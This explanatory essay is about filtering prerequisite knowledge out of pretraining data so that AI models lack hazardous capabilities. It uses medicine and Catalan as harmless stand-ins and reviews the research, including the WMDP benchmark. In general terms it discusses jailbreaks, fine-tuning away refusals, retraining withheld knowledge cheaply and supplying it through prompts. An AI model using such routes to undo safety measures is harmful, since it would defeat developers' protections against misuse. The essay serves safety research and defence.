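# Identifying the prerequisite knowledge for hazardous AI capabilities, and what filtering it from training data can guarantee

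## What does it mean to withhold the stepping stones to a dangerous skill?

Data filtering is the removal of selected material from the data used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers routinely use it to discard duplicates and abusive text. A newer use is to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous skill (the target capability), such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, by removing the knowledge the skill builds on (its prerequisites). This is attractive because a model has trouble passing on what it never learned. But it is hard to do, because much of the knowledge has harmless uses, it is scattered across many documents, and nobody fully understands which parts of it the dangerous skill depends on.

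Researchers often study data filtering by testing it on a harmless subject instead of a dangerous one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train language models that knew biology but not medicine, because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability worth measuring. Medicine shares much of its content with biology, as hazardous science does with ordinary science, so the same problems arise in both cases.

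### How a model comes to know things

A language model is a neural network: layers of simple connected units, in which a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The usual first drug for type 2 diabetes is metformin". If the model gave "metformin" a low probability at that point, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, so that the probability would be higher next time. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, the average over all N tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

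loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

A model's loss on a token is about 0.69 if it gave the correct token a probability of 50%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Better predictions give a lower loss, so researchers use the loss on medical articles as a rough measure of how much medicine a model has learned.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining runs through billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The fact about metformin ends up in the weights along with everything else, so there is no separate record of it to delete afterwards. A model can also learn about a subject from documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford recall that the early language model GPT-2 acquired some basic French from English web pages that contained a few French phrases.

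Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers also use fine-tuning to turn a pretrained model into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights in the same way as pretraining but needs far less data and computing power, so many people who could never pretrain a large model can fine-tune one.

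### Knowing facts and carrying out a task

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. Having knowledge about a task doesn't guarantee the capability to perform it. A model may correctly answer an exam question about metformin and still fail to take a patient's history, notice the failing kidneys that rule the drug out, and propose an alternative. Conversely, a model with little medical knowledge in its weights can do part of a doctor's work by reasoning from general biology or by reading a reference book it has been given.

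The difference between knowledge and capability matters because filtering acts on documents, and it is much easier to recognise a document's subject than to tell whether it will make a model better at a task. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise medical knowledge, in the hope that this would roughly pick out the text that builds medical ability. They call this a proxy, and note that some text can improve an ability without containing any knowledge from the domain. The difference also affects testing. Multiple-choice exams are easy to run but mostly measure knowledge, while a written reply to a patient's question comes closer to testing the capability itself.

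Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that can be used for both good and harm. Vaccine makers and hospital technicians need to know how microbes grow, how a toxin acts on a cell and how to keep a laboratory culture clean, but a few people could use the same knowledge to hurt others. The biology-without-medicine model presents a similar problem. Any biology course covers how the kidney filters blood, and doctors also rely on this knowledge when they set drug doses. Removing it from the training data would make the model worse at biology, but keeping it would leave the model with part of the foundation of medicine. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, treats as an open question how far a developer can target harmful information when general scientific ability helps both legitimate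 and malicious users.

### Why leave the knowledge out at all?

Most current safeguards leave the knowledge in the model and restrict access to it. A developer can fine-tune the model to refuse certain requests, or run a separate classifier that checks the conversation and blocks harmful answers. A medical model with these safeguards would still contain the fact about metformin but would refuse to give it. Users regularly find wordings, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. These safeguards are still useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers, because it can monitor use and fix a filter that fails.

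Another family of methods, known as unlearning, tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Rathi and Radford, surveying the work, conclude that current methods fail after just a few steps of fine-tuning by someone who wants the knowledge back. One explanation, which *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier research, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer of new behaviour over abilities that remain underneath, so a little more fine-tuning is enough to remove it.

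The case for filtering is strongest when the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on private hardware without the classifier that screened its answers, and fine-tune away its refusals. EleutherAI, which ran the experiment with O'Brien's co-authors, says in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that people can break such safeguards by fine-tuning even without meaning to. The developer also can't correct mistakes in copies that people have already downloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that open-weight models are some 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed models on common benchmarks. An ability that a company safeguards in a closed model this year may therefore be available without safeguards next year.

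EleutherAI reasons that even a fully jailbroken model is of little help if it is ignorant of the subject. That is plausible, but someone who has the weights and the missing texts can train the knowledge back in, so the protection depends on how hard that is. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also uses medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, finds that filtering resists such retraining better than unlearning does, and that a model resists longer still if its developer also actively suppresses the subject during pretraining. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. Restoring the lost performance took about 80 dollars' worth of computing, even for the largest model. That price deters nobody, so the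 remaining protection depends on whether an attacker can obtain suitable data and has the skill to use it. EleutherAI accordingly claims only that filtering may be enough against people who are short of data.

### Removing instructions and removing foundations

A developer who filters training data has to choose how much to remove. The narrowest choice is to remove only explicit instructions, which for medicine would mean treatment guidelines, dosing tables, surgical manuals and similar documents. These are comparatively easy to find because they state their purpose, and removing them leaves the rest of science largely intact.

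A model can sometimes work out a filtered instruction from the knowledge behind it. For example, a narrow filter might remove every document that recommends treating severe diarrhoea with a solution of salt and sugar. The training data would still include biology textbooks, which explain that the gut wall absorbs sodium and glucose together and that water follows them. If asked how to help someone dehydrated by diarrhoea, a model that reasons well could use this explanation to arrive at a drink of salt, sugar and water. It might get the proportions wrong, and many treatments are much harder to derive. But the better a model reasons, the less it needs to have seen the recipe if it has learned why the recipe works.

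The alternative is to remove the foundations too, but the developer can no longer identify the relevant documents by their stated subject. An article on transport through cell membranes does not mention patients, so a classifier will flag it only if someone has already decided that membrane transport matters for treating dehydration. That decision has to come from a list of prerequisites, meaning the knowledge or skills without which the target capability is out of reach, or much harder to reach, by a given route. A route is a set of pieces of knowledge that together suffice for the capability. Without a list, the developer can be thorough only by removing everything related to the capability, which in this case means removing most of physiology and leaving the model without a knowledge of biology.

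Rathi and Radford did not need such a list because they removed text about medicine and deliberately kept the underlying biology. Their experiment can show whether a developer can remove a subject, but not which parts of a neighbouring subject would also have to be removed if the model could rebuild medicine from them.

A developer has to choose what to filter before anyone can see what the finished model is able to do. If the developer later discovers that the list missed an item, they have to pretrain again or fall back on unlearning. Removing too much is easier to fix, because Rathi and Radford judge that a developer could train withheld material back into a model fairly efficiently. This difference gives a cautious developer a reason to remove too much, but how far to go depends on what the model loses by it.

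### Measuring what a filter does

The forget domain is the subject matter that the developer wants the model to lack, and the retain domain is the subject matter it should keep. In the running example, the forget domain is medicine, and the retain domain is biology and everything else, from law to poetry. Maiwald and colleagues judge a filter by whether it lowers performance in the forget domain without lowering it in the retain domain.

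Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the forget domain. Recall is the share of forget-domain items that the classifier flags. Suppose a collection of 10,000 documents includes 1,000 medical ones, and a classifier flags 1,200 documents, of which 900 are medical. Its precision is 900/1,200, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 900/1,000, or 90 per cent. Filtering out the flagged documents removes 300 non-medical ones and leaves 100 medical ones in the training data. Classifiers of this kind usually give each document a score, and the developer removes those that score above some threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more medical documents but, as a rule, also removes more biology documents.

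Recall measures the share of relevant documents a classifier catches, but a model may still learn a fact if even one document containing it gets through. If a medical fact appears in twenty documents and the classifier has a 90 per cent chance of catching each one independently, the chance that it catches all twenty is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 per cent. With a recall of 99 per cent, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. This calculation overstates the risk in one respect, because a model may learn little from a single surviving mention. It also understates the chance that several mentions survive together, because a classifier's errors are rarely independent. If it misses one document because of unusual phrasing, it will tend to miss others written in the same way.

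Collateral loss is the decline in benign abilities caused by filtering. Chen and colleagues express such changes as the filtered model's margin over chance divided by the unfiltered model's. On a biology test with four options per question, guessing yields 25 per cent. If the unfiltered model scores 65 per cent and the filtered one 61, the ratio is (61 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 0.9, so filtering has removed a tenth of the biology ability that the test can detect. Low precision is an obvious cause of such losses, but a filter with perfect precision could also cause them, because medical texts also explain a good deal of biology.

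### Where the method can fail

The list of prerequisites may be incomplete. Experts may overlook knowledge that they use without thinking or have never needed to put into words. Someone compiling a list for medicine would think of pharmacology but might well forget the unit conversions needed to calculate doses. Other omissions occur because nobody yet knows that one piece of knowledge bears on another.

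Even a good list requires a classifier to find its items in hundreds of millions of documents, and the classifier will make mistakes. The word "virus", for example, may refer to virology or computer security, depending on the surrounding text. Relevant knowledge also appears in documents about other subjects. The experiments in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) aimed to keep biology out of a model, but the researchers expected some biology to remain in documents without the biology label, including articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

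Finally, a model may gain the capability without training on anything on the list. A list for human medicine could cover everything medical students learn but omit veterinary science, from which a model might learn to treat dogs and then work out how to treat people. A model may also be able to use knowledge that isn't in its weights. EleutherAI found that filtered models answered questions about the withheld subject almost as well as unfiltered ones when the relevant passage was in the prompt, and a model with a search tool can fetch such passages itself.

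## When does a model need one piece of knowledge to acquire another?

When we call one piece of knowledge, X, a prerequisite for another, Y, we claim that a model needs X to acquire Y. That claim can mean three different things. They are easy to confuse because they mostly coincide in a school syllabus, but a developer who confuses them may remove the wrong documents.

### Three senses of "prerequisite"

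X is a logical prerequisite of Y if nobody can state Y without X. The rule "give the next dose after two half-lives" means nothing to someone who lacks the concept of a half-life, the time it takes for the amount of a drug in the body to fall by half. X is a practical prerequisite of Y if a person, or an AI agent working with software tools, cannot carry out Y without X. For example, a doctor has to know how well a patient's kidneys work to set the dose of a drug that leaves the body through them. X is a learning-related prerequisite of Y if a model learns Y far more slowly without X.

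The practical prerequisites for a task can differ from the logical prerequisites of the knowledge behind it. A nurse can give every dose on time by following a chart marked "every eight hours", without knowing the drug's half-life, even though the rule behind the chart logically depends on it. A doctor in Lisbon can do little without Portuguese, although no medical statement depends on Portuguese. Practical prerequisites also vary with the available tools, since a calculator or a colleague can make up for missing knowledge.

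Learning one piece of knowledge can also speed up learning another that doesn't logically depend on it. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, trained a model to give single digits of the sum of two three-digit numbers. The last digit of 106 + 071 depends only on the 6 and the 1. Yet the model learned to give the last digit in 32 per cent fewer training steps when half of its examples were for the tens digit instead.

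Models also don't always learn things in their logical order. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested versions saved during training of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. Tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is evidence of a typical sequence, but it can't show that the components made the composite tasks possible, because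 composite tasks may come later simply because they are harder.

Filtering changes the training data, so it affects the model through learning-related prerequisites. Practical prerequisites matter once the model is in use, because a user can put a missing item in the prompt. Logical prerequisites are the easiest to find in a textbook, so a list compiled from textbooks may include items that a model doesn't need and omit others that speed up its learning.

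### Alternative routes to the same capability

Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot read Catalan, and there are exactly three routes to that ability. The first, {A, B}, consists of Spanish (A), which is closely related to Catalan, and a Spanish–Catalan dictionary (B). The second, {A, C, D}, consists of Spanish, an account of how the two languages' sounds correspond (C), and a list of common Catalan words that don't fit the pattern (D). Someone who has seen that Spanish *leche* and *noche* match Catalan *llet* and *nit* can use the correspondence to guess many other words. The third, {E, F}, consists of a Catalan grammar written in English (E) and a Catalan–English dictionary (F), so it requires no Spanish.

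A graph can represent this, with a point for each item of knowledge and arrows from the items in each route to the capability. A route works only if the model has every item in it, but one complete route is enough. No item belongs to all three routes, so none is strictly necessary. A model without Spanish can still use the grammar and the English dictionary, and a model without the grammar can still use the route through Spanish.

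To block the capability, the developer has to remove at least one item from every route. Removing A and E does this, and so does removing B, C and E. The better choice depends on the benign uses of each item. Suppose removing Spanish (A) lowers scores on tests of harmless abilities by 30 points, while removing B, C and E lowers them by 2, 1 and 2 points respectively.

| Removed | Route {A, B} | Route {A, C, D} | Route {E, F} | Cost in points |
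|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blocked | blocked | open | 30 |
| A, E | blocked | blocked | blocked | 32 |
| B, C, E | blocked | blocked | blocked | 5 |

Removing the longer list sacrifices much less because it keeps Spanish. In general, removing B, C and E is better whenever losing B and C together is a smaller loss than losing A.

Computer scientists call this the hitting-set problem. Given a collection of sets, the task is to find the cheapest selection H that contains at least one member of each:

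minimise Σ cost(x) over all x in H, such that H shares at least one item with every route

With six items, anyone can solve it by hand. No known algorithm solves every large case in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), but approximate solutions would probably be good enough for a developer. The formula also assumes that the losses from filtering each item add up, which is wrong if two items support the same harmless ability.

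Overlooking a route causes much more trouble than the arithmetic does. If the developer never lists {E, F}, then A (Spanish) belongs to every route on the list, and removing it looks sufficient. The model still learns Catalan from the English-language grammar and dictionary, so the developer has given up 30 points for nothing. Removing B and C instead would give up fewer points but fail in the same way. Listing a route that doesn't work only leads the developer to remove more than necessary. Routes are easy to miss because each item can have routes of its own. Spanish may come from textbooks, from translated novels or, for a model that reasons well, from hints scattered over many documents.

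Some theories of learning don't include alternative routes to a skill. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) describes skills in levels, where a model acquires a skill only after learning all of that skill's prerequisites on the level below and at least one concept associated with the skill. If real capabilities worked this way, a developer could block one by removing whichever of its prerequisites has the fewest benign uses. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

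### Measuring which skills speed up others

Chen, Roberts and colleagues offer a way to measure learning-related prerequisites. They define a skill as a unit of behaviour with an associated dataset, such that training on part of the data improves a model's performance on the rest. They draw an edge from skill *i* to skill *j* if the model needs no more data to reach a set loss on *j* when trained on an even mixture of both skills than when trained on *j* alone.

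This condition is demanding because only half of the mixture concerns *j*. If a model needs 1,000 examples of *j* on their own, an edge exists only if 1,000 mixed examples, about 500 of them on *j*, are enough. The examples of *i* must on average be at least as useful for learning *j* as more examples of *j*. But an edge can exist even if the model could learn *j* without *i*.

The experimenters train one copy of the model on skill *j* alone and another on *j* and a second skill, for the same number of steps. They draw an edge from the second skill to *j* if training on both gives a lower loss on *j*. For *k* skills this takes *k* runs on single skills and *k*(*k* − 1)/2 runs on pairs, or 276 runs for 23 skills. They can approximate the graph with only *k* short runs by training the model on each skill and recording which other skills' losses fall. Chen, Roberts and colleagues also used a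 graph they had measured on a model with 125 million parameters to choose training data for one with 1.3 billion.

They tried the test on puzzles in which the value of each variable depends on the one before: r is 1, y is the opposite of r, b is the opposite of y. The 125-million-parameter model learned to give the third variable's value in 35.9 per cent fewer steps when its training examples were split equally among the first, second and third variables than when they were all about the third. Since only a third of the mixed examples were about the third variable, the model needed about a fifth as many of those. The effects were smaller on ordinary language. The loss on writing questions in Spanish fell by 4.1 per cent when they replaced three quarters of the training data for that task with examples of writing questions in English and answering questions in both languages.

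Whether the test finds any structure depends on how the data is divided. When the researchers sorted Alpaca, a set of instructions with model answers, by type of instruction, 97.4 per cent of all possible edges existed, so nearly every type helped with every other. The figure was 3.9 per cent for a collection of legal texts sorted by source, and 42.7 per cent for a collection of language tasks sorted by category. On the variable puzzles, grouping examples by similarity of content recovered the true skills with at most 39 per cent accuracy, whereas grouping them by how their losses fell during training reached 61 per cent. Documents with similar content can evidently train different skills, which is a problem for a filter that sorts documents by subject.

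A reduction of about a third in the training needed is discouraging for a developer who wants to block a capability, because the model trained on the target skill alone still learned it, only later. The models had also been pretrained, so they may already have known some of what the prerequisite data teaches. Removing prerequisites can keep a capability out of a model only if the capability depends on them far more strongly than this.

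### When missing steps make a task unlearnable

Experiments on parity show that a model can need one piece of knowledge to acquire another. The parity of a string of bits is whether the number of 1s in it is odd or even. Suppose a network has to learn the parity of 16 particular bits out of 64 without being told which 16 count. Partial knowledge doesn't help, because a network that has identified 15 of the 16 still gets the answer right only half the time. Training improves a network through small adjustments, but on this task small adjustments improve the answers so little that training has almost nothing to guide it.

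Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks to compute the parity of 16 bits, with and without the component tasks of computing the parity of each group of four bits. With the component tasks in the data, 27 of 40 networks learned the full task within two billion examples, and without them none of 40 did. The networks probably compute the four small parities first and then combine the results, so they never have to solve a 16-bit problem directly. This is a clean demonstration of a prerequisite for learning, but Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show effects of similar strength. They also point out that narrow training works well in many domains, and that self-driving cars, for instance, don't need to train on a broad corpus of text.

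Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove a related result about intermediate steps. The input is a string of *d* bits, half of which are relevant, and the task is to predict whether the relevant bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. For example, if the string is 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 and positions 2, 3, 5 and 8 are relevant, the relevant bits are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is "odd". In ordinary training, the network sees only the input and the answer. With intermediate supervision, it also sees the parity of the first pair of relevant bits (even) and of the second pair (odd), and learns to predict these before the answer. For longer strings, the pairs are combined into groups of four, then eight, and so on.

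With these intermediate labels, the number of training updates needed to reach any chosen error rate grows only polynomially with *d*, whereas without them the network does little better than chance unless the number of updates grows exponentially. In the proof, the bound on the training required grows exponentially with the number of earlier values each prediction depends on, but only polynomially with the number of predictions. Intermediate labels replace one prediction that depends on *d*/2 bits with many that depend on two values each. Errors accumulate across the steps, but the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. For 32 bits there are 15 steps including the last, so if each step is wrong once in a thousand times, the answer is wrong at most 1.5 per cent of the time.

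The same argument covers every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, because one can break the computation into logic gates and use each gate's output as a label. Wies and colleagues combine this with earlier results to show that polynomial-time methods can learn some of these functions only when given the labels.

These theorems assume a very wide recurrent network of an old design, in which training adjusts only one of the sets of weights. They also assume that the network always receives the correct results of the earlier steps during training. The negative result for parity holds when every update uses the full dataset, but fails for some methods that use small random batches and a specially chosen starting point. The more general negative result relies on unproven assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory. Still, Wies and colleagues found that a transformer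 (the type of network behind current language models) behaved in much the same way. It learned the 32-bit task easily with intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million steps.

If real skills behave like this, a worked solution can be a prerequisite even though every fact in it is available elsewhere. A classifier that looks for knowledge of a subject could easily miss it. But the theorem requires someone to know the right decomposition and label every step. Wies and colleagues don't establish whether a few labels would be enough, or which practical tasks need decomposition.

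Later work suggests that a model can sometimes find the steps for itself. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model sees the links of two chains in scrambled order and, given a starting point, has to name the end of its chain. Training rewards only the right answer and never shows the model the steps. The paper proves that a simplified one-layer transformer still learns to follow the chain link by link if enough of the training examples start near the end. If all of them start far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes, even after a training time exponential in the length of the chain. The proof assumes that the model is already somewhat more likely to step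 forwards than backwards, so some competence must come from pretraining.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model with 3 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems in which some variables depend on others, and tested it on problems of complexity 15. It solved 52.9 per cent after training only on problems of that complexity, 96.2 per cent after training on an even mixture of complexities 1 to 15, and 91.6 per cent after training on a mixture of 1 to 10. Training on very simple problems alone was not enough. A developer who filtered out everything above complexity 10 would therefore have barely lowered the model's score, and might have lowered it more by removing the easy problems instead. But in most subjects the easy material is also the most useful for harmless purposes.

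### Having the parts and combining them

A model can have every component skill a task requires and still fail to combine them. Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested this with invented biographies in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025). One component skill was recalling facts from training, and the other was using new facts given in the prompt. The composite task needed both. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new editor and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, whom the model knows only from training. A model that had practised the two skills separately answered 24 to 35 per cent of the composite questions correctly, depending on how unfamiliar the questions were.

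The researchers then gave several versions of the model the same reinforcement learning on 12,800 composite questions. The version that had practised both component skills nearly doubled its score, while versions that had practised only one did not generalise significantly. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the component skills are a strict prerequisite. They also found that a model with both skills improved markedly after only 50 composite examples. These results suggest that a filter that removes a component offers some protection, but one that removes only texts combining the components offers very little, since an attacker could write 50 examples in a day. However, the experiment withheld practice only during fine-tuning, and the underlying model had already learned to read and recall in pretraining.

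An experiment with even simpler components complicates the conclusion. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied to 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. Qu trained three small language models on different mixtures of single operations and combinations, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on combinations. The table shows the percentage of new combinations that each model then solved on a single attempt.

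| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| F and G | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 45 | 98 | 31 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 99 | 99 | 87 |

The models that trained on F and G separately could perform either operation almost perfectly, yet two of the three never learned to combine them. Those two never produced a correct solution during reinforcement learning, so there was nothing to reward. The third, Gemma, had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and that was enough for it to begin learning.

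The models trained on F and then on 300 combinations are the more troubling case for anyone compiling a list of prerequisites. They had never trained on G alone, and they failed almost every time when tested on it alone. A tester would have concluded that they lacked a prerequisite. But they used G correctly inside some longer solutions, and reinforcement learning raised their success rate to between 17 and 40 per cent. Qu calls this kind of disagreement a diagnostic mismatch. It may mean that the model has another way to reach the solution, that it has memorised examples, or that the test of the supposed prerequisite is poor. Separate training on G was not strictly necessary, but it helped greatly. With the same 300 combinations, it raised the final scores to between 87 and 99 per cent.

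Other recent work also finds that having the component skills is not enough to combine them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that leaving one component out of reinforcement learning harms performance on longer combinations, and that adding back short combinations containing it largely restores performance. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives as a reason that practice on single skills doesn't include applying one skill to the output of another or choosing which skill to use next, both of which a chain of skills requires. According to *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), a model given examples in its prompt must also recognise that a task is composite and match its skills to the steps of the task.

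This weakness is an unreliable safeguard. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers stored separately learned skills as small blocks of parameters and combined them in one model. Average accuracy on combined tasks was at most 7.6 per cent when the model had to apply the skills together, but between 88.2 and 100 per cent when it applied them in two separate calls. A person who knows the order of the steps, or a program that passes the output of one call to the next, can therefore combine skills that the model cannot combine itself.

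### The value of data depends on what the model already knows

How much a document contributes to a capability depends on what else the model has learned. For example, learning Spanish doesn't help a model read Catalan if it already has the Catalan grammar and the English dictionary, because the route {E, F} is complete. If the model has only the Spanish–Catalan dictionary, learning Spanish lets it read Catalan. If it has none of the other items, Spanish doesn't help yet, but it will if the Spanish–Catalan dictionary appears later in training.

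Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, call this conditional data value and write it as

Δ_f(a | θ_t, w, B_t)

Here *f* measures some ability and *a* is a change to the data, such as removing a set of documents. The value is the resulting change in *f*, given the model's current parameters θ_t, the mixture *w* of its other training data, and the remaining training budget B_t. Qu's results illustrate the dependence on θ_t. A set of 100 combinations did not help models that knew only F. When Qwen3-1.7B knew both operations, the same 100 raised its score after reinforcement learning from 0 to 45 per cent.

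Matlin and colleagues also distinguish several questions about a document's effect: how the finished model compares with one trained without the document, what giving the document very slightly more weight would do, and how two whole data mixtures compare. Answering one doesn't settle the others. With the two Catalan dictionaries, for instance, removing either alone may change nothing as long as the model can still learn from the other, while removing both may eliminate the capability. An estimate of a single document's influence therefore may not show what would happen if other documents were removed with it.

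Whether a document is worth filtering can therefore change as the training data changes. An item that was harmless on its own when the developer compiled the list may complete a route to a hazardous capability when someone adds new data during fine-tuning. An item may also stop being worth removing if the rest of the corpus comes to contain a substitute.

### What a decisive test would require

The direct way to find out whether a model needs A is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes A. Both would start from the same random weights and see the same other documents in the same order. In one model's data, neutral text of equal length would replace A, so that both train on the same amount. The experimenter would then measure the target capability in both models, and measure it again after giving both the same further training. The second measurement matters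 because in Qu's experiment, Gemma solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning but reached 48 per cent afterwards.

Even then, the result would hold only for models given the same other training data. If both models have E and F, both will read Catalan, and Spanish will appear irrelevant. If neither has E, only the model with Spanish will read Catalan, and Spanish will appear essential. Both findings would be correct. Mapping the whole graph by experiment would require training a model for every combination of items, which means 2⁶, or 64, models for six items and more than a million for twenty.

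The number of training runs multiplies again because each comparison must be repeated to account for chance. In the parity experiment by Michaud and colleagues, 13 of the 40 networks that had the component tasks still failed to learn the full task, although they differed from the successful networks only in their random starting point. An experimenter who trained just one network with the component tasks and one without would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing both fail and concluding that the components made no difference.

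Training forty tiny networks takes little compute, but a large pretraining run is so expensive that a developer can rarely repeat it even once. Small models are an imperfect substitute, because the dangerous capability may not appear in them at all. The comparison is also informative only if the model with A acquires the target capability, so for a hazardous capability the developer would have to build the model that the filter is meant to prevent.

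Matlin and colleagues suggest trials that need less compute, in which developers change the data only near the end of training or continue training from several saved versions of one model. These can show what A adds to a model at that stage. They are less useful for deciding what to filter, because most of the model's training has already included A, so the trials don't test a model trained without it.

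## How do experts draw up a list of hazardous prerequisites?

Nobody can train enough models to test every candidate prerequisite, so developers start from expert judgement. Experts describe a threat, divide it into stages and ask what a person has to know at each stage. They then sort each piece of knowledge by how much it would help an attacker and how widely people use it for beneficial purposes.

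### From a threat to a list

Security specialists call the description of the threat a threat model. It states who wants to do what, and with what training, money and equipment. As a harmless stand-in, suppose a developer wants a model that can't help an untrained person treat type 2 diabetes at home. The experts might divide the treatment into four stages: recognising the disease, choosing a drug, setting the dose and watching for side effects. They might then rate the knowledge that seems relevant to the dose like this:

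| Knowledge | Help in setting the dose | Use outside medicine | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing tables | Large | Small | Remove |
| How the kidneys clear a drug from the blood | Moderate | Large | Disputed |
| Converting grams to milligrams | Large | Very large | Keep |
| Who first made metformin | None | Small | Keep |

Unit conversion is a prerequisite, but it stays in the training data because almost everyone needs it. The history of metformin is related to the subject but doesn't help anyone set a dose.

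The ratings depend on the person in the threat model and on what that person can find elsewhere. A retired pharmacist already knows the dosing tables, so removing them from the training data hinders only a novice. Even then, removing them provides very little protection if every packet of tablets contains a leaflet giving the dose.

Dividing the task into stages helps the experts choose which knowledge to remove. Suppose the novice has an even chance of getting each of four stages right, independently of the others. The chance of getting all four right is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If removing some knowledge lowers the chance at any one stage to 10 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 1 per cent. The experts can therefore pick the stage whose knowledge has the fewest benign uses. The overall chance may not fall this far if the novice can get a friend to handle that stage, or can take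 a route outside the experts' single chain of stages.

### How the WMDP benchmark came about

One widely used public list is an exam called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, more than half of them on cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants in the three fields wrote the questions. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, worked on the exam with universities and companies, and it cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce.

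The experts began with threat models. They divided a cyberattack into four stages, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a compromised machine, and paid particular attention to the stage they considered hardest. For biology, they adapted a standard engineering cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results. They then asked what an attacker would need to find out at each stage.

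Publishing test questions that contain hazardous information would be dangerous, so Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. The bottom level is general science, which a model should keep. The top level is directly hazardous information, such as a complete set of instructions. All the questions come from the middle level, which is specialist knowledge that the researchers considered close to hazardous information but safe to publish.

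Li and colleagues looked for prerequisite knowledge in three ways. In the examples here, how to transplant a heart stands in for the hazardous knowledge. A precursor is earlier research that led to that knowledge, such as early work on transplanting kidneys. They expect a model that lacks the earlier research to lack much of what followed. A neighbour is a less sensitive item from the same topic, such as how to repair a heart valve. They used neighbours in chemistry, where a single topic can contain both innocent and dangerous questions, and chose questions near the boundary between the two. A component is a part of the whole task, such as joining two blood vessels. They used components for cyberweapons and chose ones that are mainly useful for attack, because removing defensive knowledge would also hurt the people who protect computers.

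At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Experts also flagged questions that seemed too sensitive, and the team dropped them all. Two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers helped the team check the exam against United States export-control rules. For one stage of the biological threat model, the writers relied largely on questions about history, because adding more might have released sensitive information. The published list is therefore thinner in places where the experts saw more danger.

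### Why closeness to a hazard doesn't make something a prerequisite

Of these three relations, only being a component implies that the hazardous task uses the item, and even a component may have a substitute. A surgeon who can't stitch two vessels together, for example, might use a mechanical coupler. A precursor may have come first historically but be unnecessary for anyone who learns from a later textbook. A neighbour may share only a subject with the task. For example, a model could know how to transplant a heart and know nothing about repairing valves.

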